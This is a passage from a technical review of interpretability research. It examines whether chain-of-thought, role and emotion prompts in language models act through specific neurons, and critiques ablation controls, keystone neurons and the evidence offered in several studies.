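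A random set may also be too weak a control because most neurons have small activations. Zeroing an activation of 10 usually disturbs the model more than zeroing one of 0.1, whatever the neuron does. Two studies of sparse autoencoder features correct for this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until ablating them removes about as long a vector from the residual stream as ablating the selected features does. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches features on how often and how strongly they are active. For activation replacement, the control neurons should instead be ones whose activations the prompt changes by a similar amount.

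Another control set is the neurons that the same procedure selects under the other prompt. If disabling the neurons selected under a direct prompt hurts chain-of-thought answers just as much, the procedure has probably found neurons that are important in general. Liang and colleagues used this kind of control when they swapped units between medical roles.

Testing the ablated model on an unrelated task helps show whether the damage is general. In Huang's study, ablating the selected heads affected copying more than addition, by 0.139 in log-probability, but about 8% of the random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to it.

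The two tasks should also be about equally fragile. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed increasing numbers of random units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 8,576 units zeroed, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 22.0% on competition mathematics, but only from 71.3% to 57.9% on general-knowledge questions. Someone who didn't know the units were random might have concluded that they were specialized for mathematics. Running the random control on both tasks would reveal this difference in fragility.

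The same experiment shows the value of testing several doses. Zeroing 64 random units did no harm, and zeroing 144,064 reduced every score to zero. At a very high dose, selected and random neurons look equally important, and at a very low dose, ablating either may have no effect. Researchers can vary the number of neurons ablated or move each activation only part of the way to its new value, then compare the curves for selected and random neurons.

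### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues' main finding is that a tiny set of units can be enough to disable a model. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They kept the units that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four, and zeroed more and more of them until the model failed. They call the resulting units keystone neurons, although they count channels of the attention matrices as neurons too. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 90 units out of about 1.2 million were enough:

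| Units zeroed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 144,064 random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The general-knowledge test has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers. In Qwen3 8B, zeroing the keystone neurons also reduced all four scores to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. That model could still predict text fairly well, so the zero scores may reflect trouble producing a complete answer more than a loss of knowledge or reasoning.

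Every score for the Llama model also fell to zero when Ji and colleagues replaced the activations with their averages over a response instead of with zeros. This is surprising because they report that keystone neurons vary little relative to their average. One possible explanation is that this variation is still large in absolute terms. A neuron that averages 200 and varies by 5% changes by 10, which could be more than an ordinary neuron's whole activation.

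Keystone neurons can make almost any set of highly active neurons look like the cause of a prompt's effect. Suppose researchers select the 1,000 most active neurons under a chain-of-thought prompt, and 30 of them are keystones. Zeroing the set destroys the model's accuracy, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changes it. They might conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on the neurons they selected. But the same 30 would probably also be among the most active under a role prompt or a request for a recipe, and the other 970 may contribute nothing. When Ji and colleagues repeated their search in the Llama model with different prompts, the sets of keystone neurons overlapped by 97% on average.

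Selecting neurons by how much the prompt changes their activation doesn't fully solve the problem. If a keystone neuron goes from 200 to 202 and an ordinary one from 0.5 to 1.5, the keystone neuron ranks higher because it changed more. Zeroing it removes all 202, although the prompt added only 2. Activation replacement would remove only those 2, about 1% of the activation. That is probably harmless, since rescaling the keystone neurons very slightly had little effect on accuracy in two Qwen2.5 models.

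Matching on activation size may not help either, because there may be no ordinary neurons as active as the keystones. Ji and colleagues report no control with equally active units. They did ablate units with unusually large weights, which lowered the Llama model's mathematics score to 29.5% but did not make the model collapse. A more practical check is to remove from the selected set any neurons that are highly active under several unrelated prompts, then repeat the ablation. If ablating the remaining neurons does no more damage than ablating a random set, the original effect came from the keystones.

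## Can arithmetic-related neurons explain which chain-of-thought prompts work?

Ranking neurons by activity alone tends to select neurons required for every task. In an August 2024 study of chain-of-thought prompting, Rai and Yao also required the neurons to have a meaning related to arithmetic or logic. They then compared how often these neurons were active under better and worse prompts in Llama 2 7B, a weak model by later standards.

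### Searching for neurons by the words they promote

The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on 20 GSM8K problems and, at every token it writes, note the 20 neurons with the largest activations in each layer.
2. Project each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Discard the neuron unless at least two of these tokens are on a list of seed words for some concept, such as "add", "sum" and "plus" for addition.
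4. Show GPT-4 the 20 tokens and ask whether the neuron promotes that concept.

The projection in step 2 scores each token by how much the neuron's output vector would raise that token's logit. For example, the top tokens of neuron 7027 in layer 21 include "+", "&", "plus", and the word "and" in English, Chinese and Japanese. GPT-4 labelled it an addition neuron.

GPT-4 answered about 1,300 of these questions and approved 113 neurons, although the counts for the seven concepts add up to 112. Only 27 relate to the four arithmetic operations: 18 for addition, 5 for multiplication, and 2 each for subtraction and division. Another 14 promote words about calculation, and 6 promote words about equality. The largest group, 65 neurons, promotes logical connectors such as "so", "then" and "therefore". Rai and Yao call all of these reasoning neurons. They checked the labels by hand and agreed with them.

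### How reliable are the labels?

A label of this kind describes only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Neuron 3000 in layer 11 promotes "therefore", but 20 later layers may use its output for something else. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons in several models whose output is used by later layers. When a neuron's activation depended on only one of the two numbers in a sum, its output vector often carried information for later layers and did not promote the result.

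Because Llama 2 has gated layers, a search of only the largest activations also leaves out neurons that work mainly through strongly negative values.

Many neurons also do not represent a single concept. For example, neuron 10751 in layer 27 promotes both "plus" and "minus". In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured each neuron's kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the median neuron already known to represent one concept had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, so projections in which a few tokens stand out this much are unusual. They also tried to list a neuron's concepts by taking its top tokens, setting them aside and repeating. In Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on these lists were no better than chance at predicting what activates the neuron.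 That test concerned the neurons' inputs, whereas Rai and Yao projected output vectors, but it is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a neuron's role from a short list of tokens.

### The noise test

To check whether the model needs the reasoning neurons, Rai and Yao added random noise to those neurons' output vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 11.37%. They conclude that the model needs the reasoning neurons to reason.

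With noise $\varepsilon_j$ added to its output vector $v_j$, a neuron with activation $a_j$ contributes

$$a_j(v_j+\varepsilon_j)=a_jv_j+a_j\varepsilon_j$$

The noise adds a random vector to the neuron's normal contribution, $a_jv_j$, whereas zeroing the neuron would remove that contribution. The test therefore measures how well the model performs with the noise added, which may differ a lot from how well it would perform without the neuron.

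The disturbance also grows with the activation. On the full prompt, activations averaged 2.51 for the reasoning neurons and 1.15 for the random neurons, so the noise was about 2.2 times as strong for the reasoning neurons. Accuracy also fell about 2.2 times as much when they were disturbed (12.29 points against 5.46). This match may be a coincidence, since damage need not rise in proportion to noise and the averages come from the text of the prompt, not the model's replies. But activation size alone could account for the result. Random neurons with equally large activations would have been a fairer control.

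Even when the neurons were chosen at random, the noise removed almost a third of the model's accuracy. This is surprising because the 113 neurons are only about 0.03% of the model's 352,256, and losing so few at random should hardly matter.

The results for Llama 3 8B suggest that the noise itself does the harm. The same search found 112 neurons in this model, but adding a small amount of noise to just 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to under 2%. Rai and Yao think the noise pushes the model's activations outside their normal range. That seems right, because removing random neurons from this model does far less damage. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, zeroed 320 random neurons, and the model still answered 92% of addition questions correctly.

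Rai and Yao also ran the noise test only with a chain-of-thought prompt, so it can't show whether these neurons make one prompt better than another.

### Seven prompts

To compare prompts, Rai and Yao wrote seven versions of a prompt with eight worked examples. They counted how many times a reasoning neuron was among the ten most active neurons in its layer.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Activations of reasoning neurons | Average activation |
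|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.83% | 1,119 | 2.51 |
| Without equations | 12.58% | 842 | 2.29 |
| Equations without text | 13.41% | 783 | 2.62 |
| Addition only | 13.26% | 1,350 | 2.65 |
| Multiplication only | 13.13% | 1,051 | 2.17 |
| Wrong numbers as results | 16.45% | 1,139 | 2.47 |
| Names as results | 7.58% | 1,087 | 2.50 |

Across all seven prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the number of reasoning neurons activated is only 0.12. Some of these results do fit the idea that better prompts activate more reasoning neurons. Removing the equations or the text lowers both the neuron count and accuracy, and using wrong numbers changes neither very much.

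Another problem is that the count covers the tokens of the worked examples, which the model reads before the new question. In a reply that Rai and Yao plot, the arithmetic neurons are most active in equations and the connector neurons at the beginnings of sentences. If they behave the same way in the prompt, removing the equations removes the tokens at which the arithmetic neurons are most active, so the count would fall whether or not those neurons help with the new question.

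Prompt length also affects the count. The full prompt has about 530 words and the one without text has about 300, so the length fell by more than 40% while the count fell by 30%. The reasoning neurons were therefore active more often per word in the shorter prompt, yet accuracy was lower.

The average activations are no more helpful. Removing the equations lowered the average by 0.22, but the average for random neurons, which should be a stable baseline, varied by 0.38 between prompts.

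The addition-only prompt contradicts the simple explanation that a higher count leads to higher accuracy, because it has the highest count but is less accurate than the full prompt. Rai and Yao argue that the addition-only prompt biases the model towards certain operations. Activations of addition neurons rose from 599 to 651, and those of division neurons fell from 28 to 13. However, activations of multiplication neurons also rose, from 98 to 173, although the prompt's examples contain no multiplication. An explanation that attributes poor accuracy to a low count for one prompt and to bias for another with a high count could fit almost any count.

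If the bias explanation is right, the addition-only prompt should reduce accuracy more on problems that need division than on problems that need only addition. Rai and Yao report only overall accuracy, so their results don't test this.

The examples may be part of the problem. In one of them, Jeremy listened to nine songs yesterday, which was five more than today, but the solution adds 9 and 5 to get today's number. This could encourage the model to add where it should subtract. Examples with wrong results did little harm in another version of the prompt, but they still used the right operations.

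### Names in place of numbers

In the last version, Rai and Yao replaced every calculated result with a name, so one example contains "21 - 15 = Dawson" and ends with "The answer is Dawson." Accuracy fell by more than half, but the number of active reasoning neurons hardly changed. They conclude that activating these neurons is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient.

They then compared all the active neurons at the positions of the altered results. The neurons active with wrong numbers overlapped by 63.05% on average with those active under the full prompt, compared with 14.91% for names. They take this as evidence that neuron activation can explain how well a prompt works.

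The overlap in active neurons describes the change in the prompt more than it explains the fall in accuracy. It was measured only at the tokens that the researchers changed, and replacing a number with a name is a bigger change than replacing it with another number. The active neurons would probably differ at those tokens even if accuracy had stayed the same. Comparing the active neurons at the tokens of the new question would be more useful, because those tokens are identical under all three prompts.

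The model's replies suggest a simpler explanation. In a problem about duck eggs, the model wrote "16 - 3 = Dylan eggs left" and finished with "The answer is Dylan." The name Dylan appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model seems to have learned from the examples to put a name where the result should be, which makes the answer wrong even if the steps are sensible.

Feed-forward neurons may not be the best place to look for how a model picks up a format like this. Rai and Yao acknowledge that learning from examples may require studying attention heads as well. *Failure by Interference* (2025) compares attention heads and feed-forward neurons on a task that requires the right number of closing parentheses. Boosting ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the harder versions, but boosting 60 feed-forward neurons had no effect on one of them.

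### Does more activity improve the answers?

In another experiment, Rai and Yao measured activity while the model was writing its reply. They used four prompts without worked examples:

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" | 4.47% |
| A sentence recommending a little arithmetic and a logical approach | 5.83% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 7.05% |
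| "Break this down" | 11.06% |

They found that accuracy correlated positively with the average activation of the reasoning neurons, and suggested that this activation could predict how well a prompt will work. But with only four prompts, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

The direction of causation is also unclear. A better prompt might lead the model to write more arithmetic, which would activate the arithmetic neurons. Rai and Yao checked whether replies to the better prompts contained more reasoning words and symbols, such as "then", "sum" and "+", and found no positive correlation. That weakens this explanation, but their word lists leave out numbers.

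The size of a neuron's activation is a poor guide to whether boosting it will improve a model's answers. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, multiplied the activations of selected neurons by 1.1 and tested the model on the MATH competition problems. Without any boost, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 47.71%. Boosting the most active neurons gave 47.34%, about the same as boosting random ones (47.35%). Boosting neurons that were more active in good solutions than in bad ones raised the score to 50.11%, which is 120 more problems solved out of 5,000.

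In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) selected neurons whose average activation was positive in correct solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse. They pushed these neurons towards the values typical of correct solutions whenever a classifier predicted that the model would fail. In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.32% to 89.08%, which is ten more problems solved. The gains on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions were over 13 percentage points, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 23 and 22 problems, which would make each gain three problems.

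Both studies compared good and bad solutions, not different prompts. They show that changing certain neurons can improve answers a little, but a chain-of-thought prompt may work in some other way.

### Neurons that help calculate the result

The seed-word search could easily miss neurons that help calculate results, because its word lists contain no numbers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such neurons by giving models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different arithmetic prompt, and measuring how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance when the other neurons in those layers were held at their average activations.

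Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers with 5 as the tens digit. Only 158, the correct answer, has its logit raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

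Du and colleagues used such neurons to control Llama 3 8B's answers. They identified the 320 neurons with the greatest effect on addition. Zeroing these lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7. They got the intended digit in 81.4% of cases for the ones place, 68.1% for the tens place, and only 39.0% for the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons for each digit there.

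Changing 136 to 137 on demand is much more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from adding, but this change requires neurons that influence the last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. Replacing the activations of the ones-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773, changed the answer to 573.

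The control is far from complete. Du and colleagues could change a final 0 to a 2 in 95.2% of cases, but to a 4 in only 29.9%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate for the ones place was 49.4%. They tried to label the 320 neurons by the prompts that activated them most, but only 66 matched any of the digit patterns. A neuron's highest activations therefore show only part of what it does, which is another problem for methods that consider only the most active neurons.

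These experiments used sums without worked examples or written steps, so they show what certain neurons do in a single calculation, but not how a chain-of-thought prompt affects them.

### The same calculation in three formats

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, came closer to comparing prompts by writing the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B answered 96.9% of multiplications correctly in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered most in each format and kept those common to all three.

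They then took calculations that the model got right in code or a word problem but wrong in symbols. At the last token of the symbolic prompt, they replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from the successful run. Replacing the activations of neurons that ranked in the top 50 or so of their layer in every format corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Replacing the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

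This is strong evidence that changing these neurons is enough to correct the answer, but it doesn't show what caused the error. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier can decode the correct answer from the residual stream more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, and the replaced neurons are in layers 16 and above. The replacement may therefore insert an already computed answer into a run that failed earlier, perhaps because attention brought the wrong information to the last token. If so, activations from a different calculation should make the model give that calculation's answer. Naganna and colleagues included replacements of this kind, but they discuss only the results for matching calculations and random neurons.

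The arithmetic neurons may not need to change under chain-of-thought prompts. Written steps divide a problem into single calculations, and the neurons could handle each of these as they would under any other prompt. Calculation also doesn't seem to be the main difficulty in GSM8K. If Llama 3 8B got each step right 92% of the time, as it did on the additions that Du and colleagues tested, it would complete four steps correctly 72% of the time. Yet it solved only 45.23% of the problems with a chain-of-thought prompt, so many of its mistakes probably come from choosing the wrong calculation.

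## Do role and emotion prompts engage neurons of their own?

Solved examples and written steps give a model material to use in its answer. A role ("You are a surgeon") or an emotional plea ("This is very important to my career") adds nothing about the question, so if it helps, it must change how the model uses what it learned in training. Researchers looking for arithmetic neurons could list in advance the words those neurons should promote. No such list exists for a role like surgeon, so studies of roles tend to select units by how much the prompt changes them.

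### Medical students and expert doctors

Liang and colleagues asked whether a medical role makes a model reason like that kind of doctor or only write like one. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the US licensing exam; 4,183 from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian entrance exams; and 1,083 from the medical subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

They first compared accuracy in six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy with the role prompts was within about 2 percentage points of that with the neutral and irrelevant prompts, and most of the differences were not significant. A senior role didn't help either. Qwen2.5-72B answered 72.3% of the MedQA questions correctly when prompted as a medical student and 70.7% when prompted as an expert doctor.

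They then looked inside the 7B, 14B and 32B models. For each role, they averaged each coordinate of the residual stream over all tokens, with and without the role prompt, and took the absolute difference between the two averages. They kept the four layers with the largest average difference and the top 5% of coordinates in each, or 1,024 coordinates in total for the 32B model. Then they set these coordinates to zero at every token and repeated the test.

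In the 32B model, this lowered accuracy on MedQA by 0.046 for the Chinese doctor role, 0.051 for the resident and 0.060 for the medical student. The differences between roles were not significant. Exchanging the medical student's and the resident's coordinates also made no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14B model and 0.362 in the 32B model). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in the same way under every role, and that the roles mainly change its linguistic style.

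A table in the paper casts some doubt on these figures. It lists "accuracy drops" for several strengths of ablation, and its entry for MedQA at the setting described above is 0.460, about ten times the drops given in the text. Its largest entry is 0.757, on the MMLU questions. A drop that large would take a model from 85% correct to 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The numbers could instead be the accuracies that remained after ablation, but then the strongest ablation would have left the highest accuracy. A misplaced decimal point would turn 0.460 into 0.046, which fits the text, but nothing in the paper confirms this explanation.

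The table also doesn't show the clear dose-response relationship that Liang and colleagues describe. When they ablated 3% or 5% of the coordinates, going from four layers to six made the listed drop smaller on all three question sets.

### What equal damage can mean

Even if the drops reported in the text are correct, they are weak evidence about neurons, because zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream erases everything earlier layers have written there, including information unrelated to the role.

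The method is also likely to produce similar sets for different roles, because Liang and colleagues compared each role with the same neutral sentence. Anything the role prompts share, such as length or medical vocabulary, can put the same coordinates into every set. If the sets for the medical student and the resident shared 900 of their 1,024 coordinates, exchanging them would change only 124, and the damage would be nearly the same even if those 124 were specific to a role. The paper does not report the overlap. Selecting coordinates by the difference between two roles would be a fairer test for role-specific units.

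A difference that isn't significant may still exist. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, the model answers correctly with one set of neurons ablated and wrongly with the other. The total number of correct answers would have to differ by about 20, or 1.6 percentage points, for the difference to be significant. The test would probably miss a role-specific effect of 1 point, even though that would be a fifth of a 5-point drop.

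A more basic problem is that the roles hardly changed accuracy, so there was no advantage to attribute to any unit. Ablating the units under both the role prompt and the neutral prompt would therefore not help.

Liang and colleagues also compared the states that different roles produce in the 14B model. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same questions relative to one another. The scores were between 0.96 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. But CKA subtracts the average state first, so if a role's only effect were to add 5 to some coordinate on every question, the score would still be exactly 1. A role might cause this kind of shift, since the role text is the same for every question.

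They also found that the states under role prompts differed from those under neutral prompts mainly in the first 25 layers of the 32B model, and that the difference faded after layer 35. They take this to mean that roles affect early language processing but not the core of the reasoning. However, a token's state in the early layers depends mostly on the token itself, and they averaged over all tokens. Prompts with different words would therefore differ in the early layers regardless of how the model used the role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports the opposite trend for role-play characters. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished these characters from the model's default assistant more clearly in deeper layers. Playing a character in a conversation may well require more of a model than answering exam questions as a resident.

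### Do roles change only style?

Total accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't rule out a change in reasoning. A model may choose the same option through different reasoning, or a role prompt may correct 50 answers and make 50 others wrong.

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found effects that largely cancelled out in this way when the scores were combined. They gave five medical models a one-sentence role and asked them to choose between self-care, routine care and emergency care for each patient. The role of an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 less urgent cases.

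The roles may have made the models more likely to recommend emergency care, which is usually right for a suspected stroke and usually wrong for a routine complaint. This would change the models' decisions as well as their wording, without requiring extra medical knowledge. Liang and colleagues could have missed such an effect because the answers to exam questions don't range from less to more urgent care.

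Role prompts can also lower accuracy. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that small models did worse on medical questions when told to answer as a practising physician. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 48.0% to 26.5%, which is close to chance. A drop this large may be partly due to replies that no longer state an option clearly.

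Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used better-matched prompts and replaced activations instead of deleting them. Their prompts for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student", so length and layout were the same. On average, personas with negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 compared with positive ones.

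Poonia and Jain then took questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and wrongly under another, and copied the output of one layer at a time from the correct run into the wrong one. Copying the outputs of feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 did the most to restore the correct answer. In the first feed-forward layer, copying the output at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every token. They infer that early feed-forward layers build the meaning of the persona and that attention later carries it to the answer.

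This route is plausible, but it is not evidence of persona neurons. At such an early layer, the two runs differ almost only at the persona word, so copying the layer's output there is close to swapping one word for the other. The experiments also replaced the output of whole layers, so they can't show whether the effect depends on a few neurons or on thousands.

The important components for style may be attention heads rather than feed-forward neurons. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that zeroing a few attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B sharply reduced how strongly its replies expressed the persona in the prompt, while zeroing random heads did not.

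### How much does an emotional plea help?

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that emotional pleas improve answers. Its method, EmotionPrompt, adds one of eleven sentences to a prompt, such as "You'd better be sure" or "This is very important to my career." Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks and six models, and reported relative gains of 8% on one benchmark and 115% on another.

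Both figures match the gains from the best of the eleven sentences for each task, chosen after the scores were known. The 115% is the average of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with automatically generated ones. The generated prompts started at only 2.39, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert. Averaged over all eleven sentences, the score with the human-written prompts rose from 10.16 to 10.61.

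To explain the gains, Li and colleagues measured how much each word in a prompt affected the output of Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model, when it judged film reviews. Their measure was the size of the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's vector changes slightly. Positive words such as "sure" and "success" had large gradients, and several of the emotional sentences also raised the gradients of the original instruction. The researchers concluded that the emotional words enrich the model's representation of the task.

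A large gradient shows that a word matters to the output, but the word could be making the output less accurate. The explanation also comes from Flan-T5-Large, which was a strange model to choose because the eleven sentences lowered its average score on the easier benchmark from 25.25 to 22.93.

Later tests found that emotion prompts had little effect, which leaves little to explain. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed short expressions of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. On GSM8K, this changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.8 and +0.5 percentage points, whereas rewording the question lowered it by up to almost 8 points. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion was consistently best. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports a gain of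 about 2% from encouragement and almost no change from anger.

These results don't fully refute EmotionPrompt. The models already solved about 95% of GSM8K problems, which left little room for improvement, and Zhao and colleagues' prompts expressed feelings more often than they reminded the model of the stakes. They also trained a small network to pick an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than any fixed emotion. Emotional prompts may therefore help on some questions even though they barely change the average.

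### Neurons for an emotion on request

There is much better evidence about how a model writes in an emotional tone when a prompt asks for one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, along with instructions such as "Always reply in anger." For each of six emotions, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token and subtracted the average over all six, which gave an emotion direction $e$ in every layer. They then ranked feed-forward neurons by their contribution to that direction:

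$$c_j = a_j\,(v_j\cdot e)$$

This is like the direct attribution formula, with the emotion direction $e$ in place of the answer direction. The emotion score is the residual stream's projection onto $e$, summed over the layers. On new events, zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered this score. Zeroing more neurons lowered it only a little further, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

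Much of this result follows from arithmetic. A layer adds $\sum_j c_j$ to the projection of the stream onto $e$, so zeroing the neurons with the largest $c_j$ lowers the projection at that layer by the sum of their contributions. This reduction usually persists in later layers, where the emotion directions are similar, so the total score counts it repeatedly. For random neurons, positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The ablation therefore shows that a few neurons contribute heavily to the direction, but not that the replies would be less angry without them.

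The enhancement test is stronger because it looks at the replies themselves. Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction and added the typical difference for one emotion to a selected set of neurons and attention heads. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reply had the intended emotion. They compared this method with the original instruction and with adding the whole emotion direction to the stream, and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B Instruct:

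| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion instruction | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Emotion direction added to the stream | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Selected neurons and heads changed | 99.65% | 66.2% |

In Llama, changing the selected components produces the emotion as well as asking for it does. This is good evidence that the components are sufficient to produce the emotion, although the paper's random controls cover only the emotion score, not the judged replies. In Qwen, the method always succeeded with disgust but worked in only 18.3% of attempts at anger, even at twice the strength.

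The Qwen results also weaken the claim that a few neurons dominate. Zeroing two neurons per layer lowered the anger score by 100, zeroing 32 lowered it by 498 and zeroing 512 lowered it by 837, with no clear plateau. Ablating one random attention head per layer lowered the score by 129, slightly more than ablating the head selected for anger (119). The selected heads had a larger effect than random ones only when ablated in larger groups.

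Wang and colleagues found that the neurons they chose for different emotions overlapped by only about 6%, and they suggest that each emotion has its own local circuit. But they defined each emotion's direction as its difference from the average of all six emotions. A neuron whose output points towards anger must therefore point away from the other five on average, so part of the low overlap comes from how they defined the directions.

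### Weakening neurons until accuracy falls

In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recognises emotion in a text. For every feed-forward neuron, they calculated the share of tokens on which it was active for each of six emotions and four rhetorical devices, such as metaphor and sarcasm. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which is supposed to find neurons that respond to only one category.

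Zeroing these neurons raised the model's accuracy on the task for five of the six emotions, by up to 7.92 percentage points for anger, and lowered it only for surprise. Replacing their activations with the average of the layer's other neurons also raised accuracy more often than not. Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons compensate for the loss.

There may be a simpler reason why the model could do without the selected neurons. In the printed formula, a neuron's activation shares need not add up to 1, so the entropy is low for any neuron that is rarely active. A neuron active on 0.1% of tokens for all six emotions would score 0.04, whereas one active on half of the angry tokens and no others would score 0.35. If they used the formula as printed, they would have selected the rarely active neuron over the anger neuron, and removing it would be expected to have little effect.

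They then designed an "adaptive" method that selects different neurons, the 10% whose average activation differs most between target and other sentences, and weakens them instead of zeroing them. If accuracy on a development set hasn't fallen, the method changes the selection threshold and weakens the neurons further. This method lowered accuracy by 7.85 to 14.26 percentage points for emotions and by 4.28 to 13.48 for rhetorical devices.

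Because the method adjusts the damage to the neurons until accuracy falls, a drop on the tuning data isn't evidence that those neurons matter. The drops carried over to the test sets and to other datasets, so they aren't flukes. But Zheng and colleagues don't report applying the same procedure to a random group of neurons, which might have lowered accuracy just as much.

### Emotion or the words for it?

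A neuron that is active on "I was devastated by the loss" may respond to grief or just to the word "devastated". *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that the two explanations make the same predictions whenever the emotional texts contain emotion words.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested them against each other with 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with a photograph and a small urn across from her seat. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. They did slightly worse at naming which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, scoring 4.6 to 6.6% lower than on texts with emotion words in the smallest models and 1.1 to 1.9% lower in the larger ones.

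The models therefore use more than keywords to tell emotions apart, though keywords help. Keywords can also change which components appear important. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, disabling the most important attention layer lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. Keeman wrote all the scenes alone, without having a panel of readers check them, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other texts.

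Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They used stories to derive a direction for each of 171 emotions, then tested the directions on messages that imply an emotion without naming it. The directions also responded when only a number changed, such as the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. Because these directions are in the residual stream, many neurons may share them.

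In Wang and colleagues' study, the confound comes from the instruction. The events contain no emotion words, but the instruction does, and the word "anger" or "sadness" is the only difference between the six runs. The neurons they identified could respond to anger in general or to an instruction that contains the word. Instructions that describe an emotion without naming it, such as "Reply as if someone had just cheated you", would show whether the same neurons are involved.

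### From an angry reply to a correct answer

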